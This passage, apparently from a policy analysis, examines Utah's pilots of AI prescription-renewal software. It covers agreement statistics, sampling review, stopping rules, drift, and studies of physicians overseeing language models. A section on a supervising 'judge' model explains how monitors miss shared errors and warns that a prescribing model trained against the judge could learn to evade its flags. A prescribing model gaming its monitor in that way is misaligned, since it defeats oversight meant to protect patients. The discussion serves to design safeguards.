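Doctronic cites 97% agreement with human doctors, while the state's headline figure for the same reviews is 91%. The state's figure counts only the first physician's verdict, while Doctronic's counts approval by either of two physicians as agreement, as the Marginal Revolution blog post *Doc in a Box* (2026) notes.

The two figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the physicians would disagree with each other. In every 100 renewals, the first physician objected to 9, and the second upheld about 3 of those objections. If the second physician is equally strict, they would also object to 9 in every 100, so the other 6 objections must concern renewals that the first physician approved. Nobody asked for a second opinion on those. For 100 renewals, the full picture would look like this:

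| | Second physician approves | Second physician objects |
|---|---|---|
| First physician approves | 85 | 6 |
| First physician objects | 6 | 3 |

By this estimate, the software scores 97% if one physician's approval is enough and 85% if both must approve. Any report of agreement therefore needs to include the approval rule used to calculate it.

The two physicians would agree with each other on 88 renewals in 100, which is close to the software's 91% agreement with the first physician. The state's slides show the same pattern, with reviewers agreeing with the software as often as with each other. This is good evidence that the software judges the facts it is given about as well as a doctor does. A single review is also imprecise. The verdict on 12 renewals in 100 would depend on which physician read the case, so a doctor measured this way would also fall short of a 98% pass mark.

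### January to September 2026

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and KUER, a public radio station in Utah, published it on October 22, 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. It also reports that 13 of the renewals physicians reviewed raised safety concerns, and that both reviewing physicians disagreed with the software in those cases.

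The number of completed requests is surprisingly low. In the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and 72% of 2,317 would be about 1,670. The 72% probably leaves out some requests, perhaps those from patients who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the formulary. If so, it exaggerates how useful the service is, because only about a quarter of all requests ended in a renewal by the software.

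The 13 safety flags may be the 3% of renewals that fall outside the company's 97% figure. If both physicians objected to 3% of renewals, 13 such cases imply about 430 renewals, which is consistent with a total below 600, and the later data are no worse than the earlier data. But in the earlier data the physicians objected because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, whereas these 13 cases involved safety concerns.

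If the 13 cases came from fewer than 600 renewals, they make up at least 2.2%. With exactly 600 renewals, the underlying rate would plausibly be between roughly 1.2% and 3.7%. A rate of 2.2% would miss Legion's first pass mark, even though it includes only cases in which both physicians objected.

Doctronic reports no adverse events, but physicians may have stopped all 13 renewals before they reached a pharmacy. Those 13 cases are therefore better evidence of what the software would do alone than the absence of injuries is. The state has little reason to worry if they involved a missing blood pressure reading for a healthy patient, but phase two should wait if even one involved a blood thinner for someone who was bleeding. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state, and they could largely settle how serious the cases were by publishing the drug, the concern and the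 likely harm in each.

The low volume is also a problem if the rule does require physicians to review 250 renewals in each class, or 2,250 in total. At fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, that would take more than 33 months, and the least common classes would take longest. Doctronic's agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The company could reach phase two in every class within that time only if it had many more patients or the state relaxed the rule.

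### Stronger evidence

Blinded independent review would be the easiest improvement. As in the 1979 test of MYCIN, Utah could mix the software's renewals with ordinary doctors' renewals, all in the same format. Physicians with no tie to the company would judge each renewal against the patient's full record, without knowing whether it came from the software or a doctor. The results would show how the software compares with current practice, which is also imperfect.

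The organizers could add cases with a known danger to measure how much the reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 such cases, their detection rate is 60%, and the state can adjust its estimate of the error rate accordingly. According to Utah's slides, a third-party evaluation of Doctronic has begun, and FOX 13 reported that the state announced outside evaluators along with its new pilots in October. But independent reviewers who see only what the software collected will miss the same hidden problems as the company's physicians.

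Silent running would deal with that weakness. A clinic would handle renewals as usual while the software also decided on each request, without anybody seeing or acting on its decision, and researchers would later compare the two. The clinicians would have the patient's chart, the software could not sway them, and its errors would harm nobody. Cases in which a clinician refused a renewal because of a laboratory result and the software approved it would show directly how missing records make the software's decisions worse.

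A large health system could also supply enough cases to find rare errors. If 3,000 cases passed without an error, the highest plausible error rate would be 0.1%, and 30,000 would lower it to 0.01%. In October, Utah announced agreements with two major health systems for future AI pilots, according to Holland & Knight, and these systems might be suitable places to try it. The main drawback is that patients would have to answer the software's questions as well as go through the usual process. They might answer less carefully, or more honestly, than if their medication depended on the answers.

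Silent running still uses the clinician's decision as the standard, and many clinicians can make the same mistake. Most cardiologists would have approved of the usual defibrillator settings before the MADIT-RIT trial found fewer deaths with settings that delivered treatment less readily. Discovering this required comparing patients' outcomes, which an agreement rate does not measure.

A randomized trial of prescribing software would assign patients by chance to the software or the ordinary route, then compare outcomes such as hospital admissions, bleeding, uncontrolled blood pressure and days without medicine. Randomization would also solve a problem that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy raised in its May memorandum, that nobody knows how the people who choose Doctronic differ from other patients. If they are younger and healthier, for instance, the software will look safer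 than it is.

Such a trial would have to be very large to detect rare harm. If ordinary renewals lead to serious harm in 1 patient in 1,000 and the software doubles that rate, the trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Benefits are easier to measure because the outcomes are more common. In its early update on the pilot, the state acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. If the software reduced the share of patients who run out of medicine from 20% to 15%, a trial with about 900 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Doctronic's 2,317 requests in nine months might have been enough for a trial of that size.

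## Supervision once nobody reviews each case

In the last phase of Doctronic's pilot, physicians will review 5–10% of each month's renewals, after pharmacies have received them. For the rest, patients will depend on checks that are broader or faster than a physician's review but less thorough.

### The remaining checks

| Check | Cases it covers | Problems it can reveal | Time until a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
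| Automated monitoring | All | Broken rules, odd conversations, sudden changes in the approval rate | Seconds to weeks |
| Pharmacist | Every renewal a pharmacy fills | Clashes with other drugs, unusual doses | Usually before the first tablet |
| Sampled review | 5–10% | Poor judgment on the recorded facts | A month or more |
| Patient complaints | Patients who notice a problem and report it | Side effects, delays, the wrong drug | Days to weeks |
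| Incident reports | Injuries the company hears about | Serious harm | Days to months |
| Outcome tracking | Patients whose medical records researchers can link | Harm that nobody had connected with the renewal | Months to years |

The pharmacist is the only person on this list who can routinely step in before the patient takes a tablet. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics points out that pharmacists can also measure blood pressure when somebody wants more lisinopril, which Doctronic's software cannot do. Few will measure it unless something looks wrong, and mail-order pharmacists never meet the patient. From phase two, Doctronic must also track how often pharmacists send renewals back. If that share rose from 1% to 4% for one drug, for example, it would be an early sign of a fault.

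Patients can complain directly to the state. Doctronic must show them a phone number or web address for the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy before its software handles their request. In the first three months, the office received only customer-support questions this way. Patients will notice a rash or the wrong tablet, but they can't feel their potassium rising, and someone who bleeds may blame the drug without suspecting the decision to renew it.

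The agreement also requires Doctronic to report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but sets no deadline. A hospital that treats a stroke may not know that software renewed the patient's blood thinner, and would then have no reason to tell the company. If Doctronic heard about 1 injury in 10, there would be a 35% chance that ten injuries produced no report.

Outcome tracking avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to suspect the software. Suppose 2% of patients on a blood thinner normally have a serious bleed each year, so researchers would expect about 20 bleeds among 1,000 patients. If they found 30, the state should investigate, because chance alone would produce 30 or more only about 2% of the time. But this result would take a year to get, and the researchers would still have to rule out that Doctronic's patients were sicker to begin with.

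### How far a sample reaches

Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals in a month and five of them are dangerous. If physicians read a random 10%, each dangerous renewal has a 90% chance of escaping review, so the chance that all five escape is:

0.9⁵ = 0.59

With a 5% sample, it is 0.95⁵, or 77%. These odds improve if the fault lasts, but slowly.

| Months with five dangerous renewals each | Dangerous renewals so far | Chance that a 10% sample has missed all of them | Chance that a 5% sample has missed all of them |
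|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 3 | 15 | 21% | 46% |
| 6 | 30 | 4% | 21% |

Even this assumes that physicians recognize every dangerous renewal they read. If they recognize 60%, a 10% sample catches an average of only 6% of dangerous renewals, and the chance of missing all five dangerous renewals in the first month is 73%. Sampling can show that the software has a lasting fault, but it offers little protection to the individual patient. A patient with a 30-day supply may have taken every tablet before a monthly review begins.

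Physicians can find far more of the dangerous renewals with the same 100 reviews by choosing which renewals to review. If 100 of the 1,000 renewals are for high-risk drugs such as apixaban, and three of the five dangerous renewals are among them, physicians who review those 100 will see all three.

| How physicians divide 100 reviews | Chance of missing all five | The same, if all five are among the other drugs |
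|---|---|---|
| 10 high-risk, 90 other | 59% | 59% |
| 50 high-risk, 50 other | 11% | 75% |
| 100 high-risk, none of the others | 0% | 100% |

Splitting the sample evenly between high-risk and other drugs is the best of the three plans. It cuts the chance of missing every error from 59% to 11%, and physicians still see some of the renewals that everybody assumes are safe. The state would have to correct for the uneven sample when it estimates the overall error rate, because each high-risk renewal in the sample stands for 2 renewals and each of the others stands for 18. If physicians found two errors in the first group and one in the second, the state would estimate 2 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 22 errors in 1,000 renewals, or 2.2%, although 3% of the cases physicians read had errors.

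Doctronic's agreement doesn't require extra attention to high-risk drugs. It also sets the review sample as a percentage of cases, which works badly for a small service. The software completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most about 65 a month, so a 5–10% sample would be three to seven cases. With nine drug classes, some would get no review in most months. One physician could read all 65 cases in about five and a half hours a month, at five minutes each, so there is little reason to sample until the service has grown.

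Physicians will review Nolla's final-phase sample weekly, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). That article describes the second-phase reviews as daily, while HealthDay describes them as weekly.

### A second model as supervisor

Doctronic's second language model evaluates every conversation, including those that a sample would leave out, and can raise an alarm within seconds. Whether this helps depends on how many errors it catches and how many false alarms it produces.

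Suppose 50 of 10,000 renewals contain a serious error. A judge that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound renewals would flag about 540 cases. A physician who read all of them would find 40 errors, while one who read 540 cases chosen at random would find two or three. The judge is therefore worth having even though 93% of its flags are false, as long as somebody reads the flagged cases and doesn't get into the habit of dismissing them.

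The ten errors that the judge missed are hard to find because they are scattered among about 9,460 renewals without a flag. A random sample of 500 of those renewals would contain none of the errors 59% of the time. Planted errors are a better test of the judge, as they are of human reviewers. If the company feeds in 100 realistic conversations with known errors and the judge flags 80, its true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Doctronic's agreement sets no detection rate for the judge and does not list the judge's flags among the required contents of the monthly reports.

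The planted errors have to include some that the first model fails to detect, because the judge may miss the same ones. For example, a judge built on the same model as ChatGPT Health might well accept ChatGPT Health's reasons for discounting the carbon dioxide in the asthma patient's blood. A judge from another developer is less likely to repeat the mistake, but no judge can detect that a potassium result is missing if it reads only the conversation.

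The best remedy is to give the judge information that the prescribing model lacked. For example, the judge could run again a week later with any new laboratory results and pharmacy records. The company should also avoid training the prescribing model to reduce the number of flags, because the model could learn to write conversations that the judge doesn't flag while still making as many errors.

### ADVOCATE

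The US government is funding a more ambitious supervisory system through ADVOCATE, a programme to build AI agents for heart disease that the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) announced on January 13, 2026. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), the agents are meant to read patient records, help with appointments, and write and modify prescriptions. Writing and modifying prescriptions goes well beyond Doctronic's renewals, because changing a dose is a new treatment decision.

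ARPA-H has since chosen three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, to build agents for patients with heart failure, and Stanford University to build the supervisor. Stanford's design has three stages, each using more computing power than the last. The first filters for outliers, the second applies fixed rules, and the third is an agent that researches a case in depth and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. ARPA-H has not described the stages in more detail, but the first might flag a diuretic order because the dose is four times what similar patients get. The second might find that the dose breaks a rule about kidney function. The third might read the record and the guidelines, and report that the agent that placed the order relied on a blood test from before the patient's kidneys got worse.

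This saves money because the expensive agent looks at only a few cases. But if a case must look unusual to get past the first stage, the system can miss errors such as an ordinary dose of a common drug given to someone who should have stopped taking it last week. Stanford could reduce this risk by sending a random sample of ordinary cases straight to the third stage.

At Updoc, one of the three companies, a language model talks to the patient, but each action must pass a separate set of rules written by clinicians before the system carries it out. These rules can prevent only the kinds of harmful order that the clinicians foresaw. Stanford's supervisor could notice an unforeseen problem, though perhaps after the order has gone out.

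Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, considers the supervisor harder to build than the agents that treat patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. The supervisor is supposed to work for any disease, and Warraich would like its code to be open. If it is, Utah could eventually use it to supervise Doctronic's renewals.

Treatment decisions without review of each case are still some way off. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme, and the companies have 24 months from their awards to apply for FDA authorization. The announcement includes no figure for how many errors the supervisor catches. The evaluation plan is good, though. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will assess the systems independently, and the health system Kaiser Permanente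 will test the agents silently alongside normal care and in randomized trials. The main gap is that only one team is building a supervisor, so the evaluators will have no rival design to compare it with.

### Drift and software updates

Drift is a change in a system's accuracy over time because patients, medical practice or the software have changed. It can therefore occur even when nobody has modified the software. For example, an advertising campaign might bring in older patients with weaker kidneys, or a new guideline might lower the safe dose of a drug.

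Counting escalations can reveal some drift. If the software normally escalates 28% of requests, a month with 1,000 requests should produce about 280 escalations, and chance alone will rarely take the number below 250 or above 310. A count of 200 therefore means that something has changed. A normal count is weaker evidence that the software is still working properly, because it may be escalating the wrong requests.

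Replacing the language model is riskier than a slow change in the patients, because it can alter every step that depends on the model. The company would need to repeat at least four tests:

- Hard stops. If Legion's software passes 300 test conversations without a miss for each of its four medical hard stops, the highest plausible miss rate is 1%, which takes 1,200 conversations in all.
- Fact-finding. The new model may ask different questions or misread different answers.
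- Risk estimates. A patient whom the old model put at a 5% risk may get 2% from the new one, which makes the same escalation threshold more lenient.
- The judge. A supervisor tuned to the old model's mistakes may overlook the new model's.

Replaying old conversations shows how the new model judges answers that the old model collected, but not whether it would have asked about dizziness itself. To test that, the company needs fresh conversations with people, or at least with simulated patients. It can then run the new version silently alongside the old one and have physicians read the cases where they differ. If the versions disagree on 30 of 1,000 requests, the review takes a morning. Comparing average scores is not enough, because a new version that corrects 20 mistakes about antihistamines and adds five about blood thinners scores better but is more dangerous.

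Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not require such tests. The company must keep its test systems separate from the live service and verify the integrity of its software. These measures protect against accidents and tampering, but not against a planned update that turns out badly. The company's proposal describes the software so generally that Doctronic could probably replace the language model without asking the state for an amendment. Slides from the State of Utah list drift assessment only as part of one possible model for long-term regulation.

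Utah could copy the FDA's procedure for updates to medical devices. Under a law passed in 2022, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, the method and pass mark for testing each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release those changes without asking again, as long as they pass their tests. For any significant change outside the plan, or any change that fails its tests, the maker must submit a new application or drop the change.

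For renewals, a plan might allow Doctronic to retrain the software that reads labels if it gets at least 1,990 of 2,000 test labels right and never mistakes one dose for another. It would not allow the company to add insulin to the formulary. Such plans suit narrow changes better than replacing a whole language model, because nobody can list the side effects of a replacement in advance. After a replacement, the software should go back to prior review for a while.

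Michelle Mello's warning about scope creep applies to the system's permitted task as well as its code. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company left out all injected drugs for safety but hopes to add some, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe. That order is reasonable. The danger is in many small steps, such as a few more drugs, a slightly higher threshold for escalation or a longer gap between doctor's visits, each of which looks harmless compared with the one before. If a regulator accepts five updates in a row that each raise the rate of serious errors by 10%, the final rate is 61% above the original. The regulator would prevent this by comparing each update with the version the state first approved.

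Mello also criticized the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation after deployment, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since started such an evaluation, and its slides list Mello as an adviser.

### Who supervises, and who can stop the software

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing supervise Doctronic, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). They depend mostly on what the company sends them. Each month, Doctronic must report how many requests its software accepted and denied, how many of those a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also send complaints and a random selection of redacted cases. A fault that begins just after one report could go unreported for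 a month. The state had received two monthly reports after about three months of operation.

*Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's guide for companies that want to join the sandbox, adds a monthly meeting, an open channel for reporting adverse events and a quarterly public report. The report should compare how often the software disagrees with physicians to a measured rate of disagreement between physicians, which would settle the argument over 91% and 97%. But it doesn't have to include the number of injuries or complaints, so the public could learn how often doctors disagreed with the software without learning whether anyone was hurt.

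Either side may end the agreement at any time, and Doctronic would then lose its protection from enforcement by the licensing division. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can first demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. The medical board has no such power, and the state turned down the board's April request to suspend the pilot.

If the software had a fault with blood thinners, terminating the agreement would also stop it from renewing hay fever tablets, so officials may hesitate to terminate. The state can require changes instead, but the agreement doesn't list any events that would oblige the state to act. It also doesn't name a person at Doctronic who must switch the software off, or specify who would contact patients already taking drugs that the software should not have renewed.

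Much of the outside expertise comes from volunteers. Besides the ten clinicians who are reviewing Doctronic's data, the state keeps a roster of health professionals who assess proposals for new pilots. On its *Contact Us* page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy invites people from any health profession to join and doesn't require a Utah licence. In its slides, the state asks the medical board for help with about 40 new proposals. A full proposal is typically 20 to 50 pages, so if all 40 reached that stage, reviewers would have 800 to 2,000 pages to read before looking at any patient's case. Relying on volunteers is workable for deciding which pilots to allow, but they can't replace paid staff who monitor the pilots afterwards.

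Utah may start using paid auditors. In June 2026 the state office was still exploring third-party auditors and a standard audit, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*. In October it announced partnerships with outside evaluators. Two health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, signed agreements with the state that month, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Staff from the University of Utah and Intermountain also sit on the state's advisory group. That overlap is hard to avoid in a small state, but those advisers should not assess their own employers' pilots.

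Nolla has a similar problem. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is also on the physician team that oversees the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. This makes the physician chosen by the licensing board even more important.

National bodies are only beginning to work on these questions. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* describes two voluntary efforts. The AMA published a framework in October 2026 of questions about the evidence, oversight and accountability that agentic AI needs. The Federation of State Medical Boards convened a group to write recommendations.

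### A stopping rule

Utah could write the conditions for stopping into each agreement before the results come in. Officials would then not have to decide under pressure whether a bad month justifies stopping. Under the rule proposed here, a "pause" means a return to prior review, so patients can still get their tablets.

1. The company pauses a drug class on the same day if the software misses a hard stop, or if one of its renewals probably contributed to a death or a hospital admission.
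2. The company pauses all drugs once physicians have rated four renewals unsafe within a batch of 200 reviewed cases.
3. The company reports serious harm to the state within 24 hours. If it misses that deadline or a monthly report, the service pauses until the report arrives.
4. After a pause under the first two conditions, only the state can lift it, in writing, once the company has found the cause and the corrected software has passed its tests.

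The first condition has a precedent. Holland & Knight reports that Nolla can move to a later phase only if its software has missed no hard stops and matched the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time. If a single missed hard stop can keep the software under review, it should also be enough to bring review back after it has ended.

The number four in the second condition is a compromise between stopping good software by bad luck and leaving bad software running.

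| True share of unsafe renewals | Chance of a pause within 200 reviewed cases |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 2% | 57% |
| 3% | 85% |
| 5% | 99% |

A false alarm takes up some physicians' time and delays some renewals, but a missed fault can injure patients, so the state could reasonably choose three instead of four. A fault that endangers 1 patient in 1,000 would go undetected with either number, so the first condition is triggered by a single case.

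Suppose an update makes the software worse at recognizing signs of bleeding. A pharmacist learns that a customer whose apixaban was just renewed has black stools, sends the customer to hospital and calls Doctronic. Doctronic sees in the log that the patient had told the software about the stools. It pauses renewals of all blood thinners that afternoon, tells the state by the next day, and phones everyone who has had a blood thinner renewed since the update. Loratadine renewals continue. Meanwhile, physicians reading the ordinary sample find unsafe renewals at cases 23, 61, 88 and 119. After the fourth, the software can no longer renew any drug on its own, even though the batch hasn't reached 200. When the state lets it resume, the count starts again from zero.

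Doctronic's first nine months would probably have triggered the second condition. Fewer than 600 renewals make at most three batches of 200, so at least one batch must have contained five or more of the 13 renewals that both physicians flagged over safety. The rule might not have applied if physicians had rated most of those cases as minor, but the state would have had to publish the ratings to show it.

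The rule also depends on how quickly physicians fill a batch. With 1,000 renewals a month, reviewing a 10% sample would fill one in two months. At Doctronic's present volume, the same sample would take about 30 months, longer than the 24 months the agreement can last. Reviewing every case at that volume would take about three months.

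## Whether a clinician's check makes treatment safer

The stopping rule returns faulty software to prior review, which protects patients only if physicians prevent more harm than they cause by changing sound decisions. Testing this requires comparing three arrangements on the same cases: a clinician alone, a clinician with the system, and the system alone. Many studies leave one out. A trial that only compares clinicians with and without the system can show that the system helps them, but researchers also need results for the system alone to tell whether a clinician's review improves its decisions.

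### Clinician, system and both together

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early comparison. The researchers gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases and randomly assigned half to use GPT-4, then a leading language model. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

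The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested neither explanation. As in the MYCIN evaluation, people had already collected and summarized the facts. Goh and colleagues warned against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

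The same group tested decisions about patient care in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024). According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 physicians by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. It reports the same result in a 2026 diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, whether physicians saw the model's opinion before or after forming their own.

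Two studies from 2026 allow a three-way comparison with other systems. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each, mostly about diagnosis and treatment. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with citations from a system called CORA and could change their own. The published counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions.

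Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied treatment more directly in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI system in the study compares a patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death. The researchers gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex written cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case.

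| Study and measure | Clinician alone | Clinician with system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Chanda and colleagues, correct answers in dermatology | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, best treatment in complex sepsis | 47.1% | 56.3% | 31.8% |

In the first two studies, the system did best alone. In the third, physicians who saw its recommendation chose far better treatments than they would have by always following it. They also did better than physicians without advice, though that difference could be due to chance.

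Sivaraman and colleagues applied the sepsis system to the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that following it would have led to better results overall than the doctors' actual decisions. Its advantage disappeared in some groups of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. A regulator who saw only the overall result might have removed doctors from the cases where they were most useful.

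The physicians often improved on bad advice without rejecting it outright. When the recommendation was poor, 39% chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, compared with 26% of physicians who had no advice. The format of the advice also affected their choices, and physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose the best treatment only 43% of the time.

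Most evidence from real patients compares the clinician alone with the system alone. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports on a study in which an OpenAI model and two experienced physicians diagnosed emergency patients from their hospital records. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* gives the number of patients as 76. At triage, the model was right 67% of the time and the doctors 50–55%. With more information, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70–79%.

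That is good evidence that a model can reason from untidy notes, but a nurse had already seen the patient and written some of those notes. The model and the doctors both worked from text, so the doctors could not notice how the patient looked or sounded. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

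*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared how Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, and 21 primary care physicians managed treatment over several visits in 100 simulated cases. Specialists judged AMIE's treatment decisions to be at least about as good as the physicians'. The task resembles the work of Utah's pilots more than a diagnostic puzzle does, but actors played the patients.

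### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Trust or Verify?*, the registered plan for a trial on the subject, lists possible causes such as overconfidence in technology, a sense that responsibility is shared, and the wish to save mental effort. A reviewer does not have to be lazy to show this bias, since there is good reason to trust a system that is usually right.

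*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a 2025 trial in Pakistan. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each received six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

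Patel, who writes a newsletter on health care, gives average scores of 73.3% for physicians exposed to the errors and 84.9% for the others. These differ by 11.6 points, but the reported gap was 14 points, presumably after statistical adjustment. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the raw gap on the other three was about 23 points.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. The advice contained errors in half the cases, far more than a company would tolerate in a prescribing service. But fewer errors would not necessarily make reviewers better at spotting them, because a physician who sees one dangerous renewal in 200 has less reason to stay alert than one who sees three errors in an afternoon.

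Evidence that looks convincing can make the problem worse. In the dermatology study, physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong in 48 decisions. When the physician thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Adding citations to each renewal may therefore help reviewers accept good decisions but also make them less likely to reject bad ones.

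Labeling advice as AI-generated may not make people more careful either. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist. Doctronic labels its renewals as AI-generated, but this probably does little to make people check them more closely.

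More specific warnings seem to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the suggestions contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The benefit depends on the other models detecting the error, so a mistake that all of them share could still get a green light.

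### Physicians who review an AI consultation

Google has tested a form of prior review in which a physician checks the system's work after its conversation with the patient. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a version of AMIE interviewed actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE was not allowed to give a diagnosis or personal advice during the interview. It wrote a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A physician later read and edited these, then decided whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

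Physicians spent about 40% less time on review than on a full text consultation in an earlier study. However, their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13.

The same physicians also reviewed notes by human clinicians, without knowing who had written them. They improved the diagnoses in 12 of the 60 notes by early-career physicians and 10 of the 60 by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A reviewer can improve a weak draft more than a strong one, so checks may help less as the software improves, even if the reviewers stay just as good.

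The reviewers also depended on AMIE's questions, which covered only 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, although the human interviewers covered even fewer. A physician who notices the gap can ask for a follow-up consultation, but may otherwise approve a plan that is sensible for the wrong problem.

Google then tested AMIE at a clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 adults before urgent care appointments while a physician watched each conversation live. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke up about three. In one case the physician ruled out a possible emergency, in another the physician explained when to seek emergency care, and in the third the physician corrected AMIE, which had treated a past operation as upcoming.

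AMIE also wrote treatment plans, which nobody showed to the patients or their doctors. Evaluators compared these with the clinicians' plans for 98 patients, without being told who had written which, and found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. Since the clinicians had access to AMIE's notes, this was close to a comparison, in real patients, of the system alone with a clinician and the system together. However, the clinicians had the added advantage of being able to examine the patients.

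Human judgement can lower costs, a benefit that a safety score leaves out. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reports that across 200 cases, language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Unneeded tests can also harm patients, for example through false alarms.

The Boston study gives little reassurance about rare harm. There were no safety stops in its 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

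The AMIE study also showed how a check can fail without anybody misjudging a case. In 16 of the 60 surveys (27%) that clinicians returned after the appointments, they reported that they had not had a chance to review AMIE's transcript or summary. This did little harm because the clinicians still saw the patients themselves. But if a physician's approval is the only check before a prescription reaches the pharmacy, a physician who approves it without reading the transcript leaves the treatment unchecked.

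### Software that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, a language model checks the clinician's work rather than the reverse. Patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for one. The officer examines the patient and makes every decision, while the model reads the record in the background. A green mark means that the model has found no problem, and a yellow mark means that it has advice. A red mark means that the officer must read a warning before continuing, but doesn't have to follow it.

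*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used it. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 50%.

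OpenAI, whose model Penda used, paid for the study and helped analyse it. Blinding the raters limits the effect of this conflict of interest, but they agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. They also judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better note-taking.

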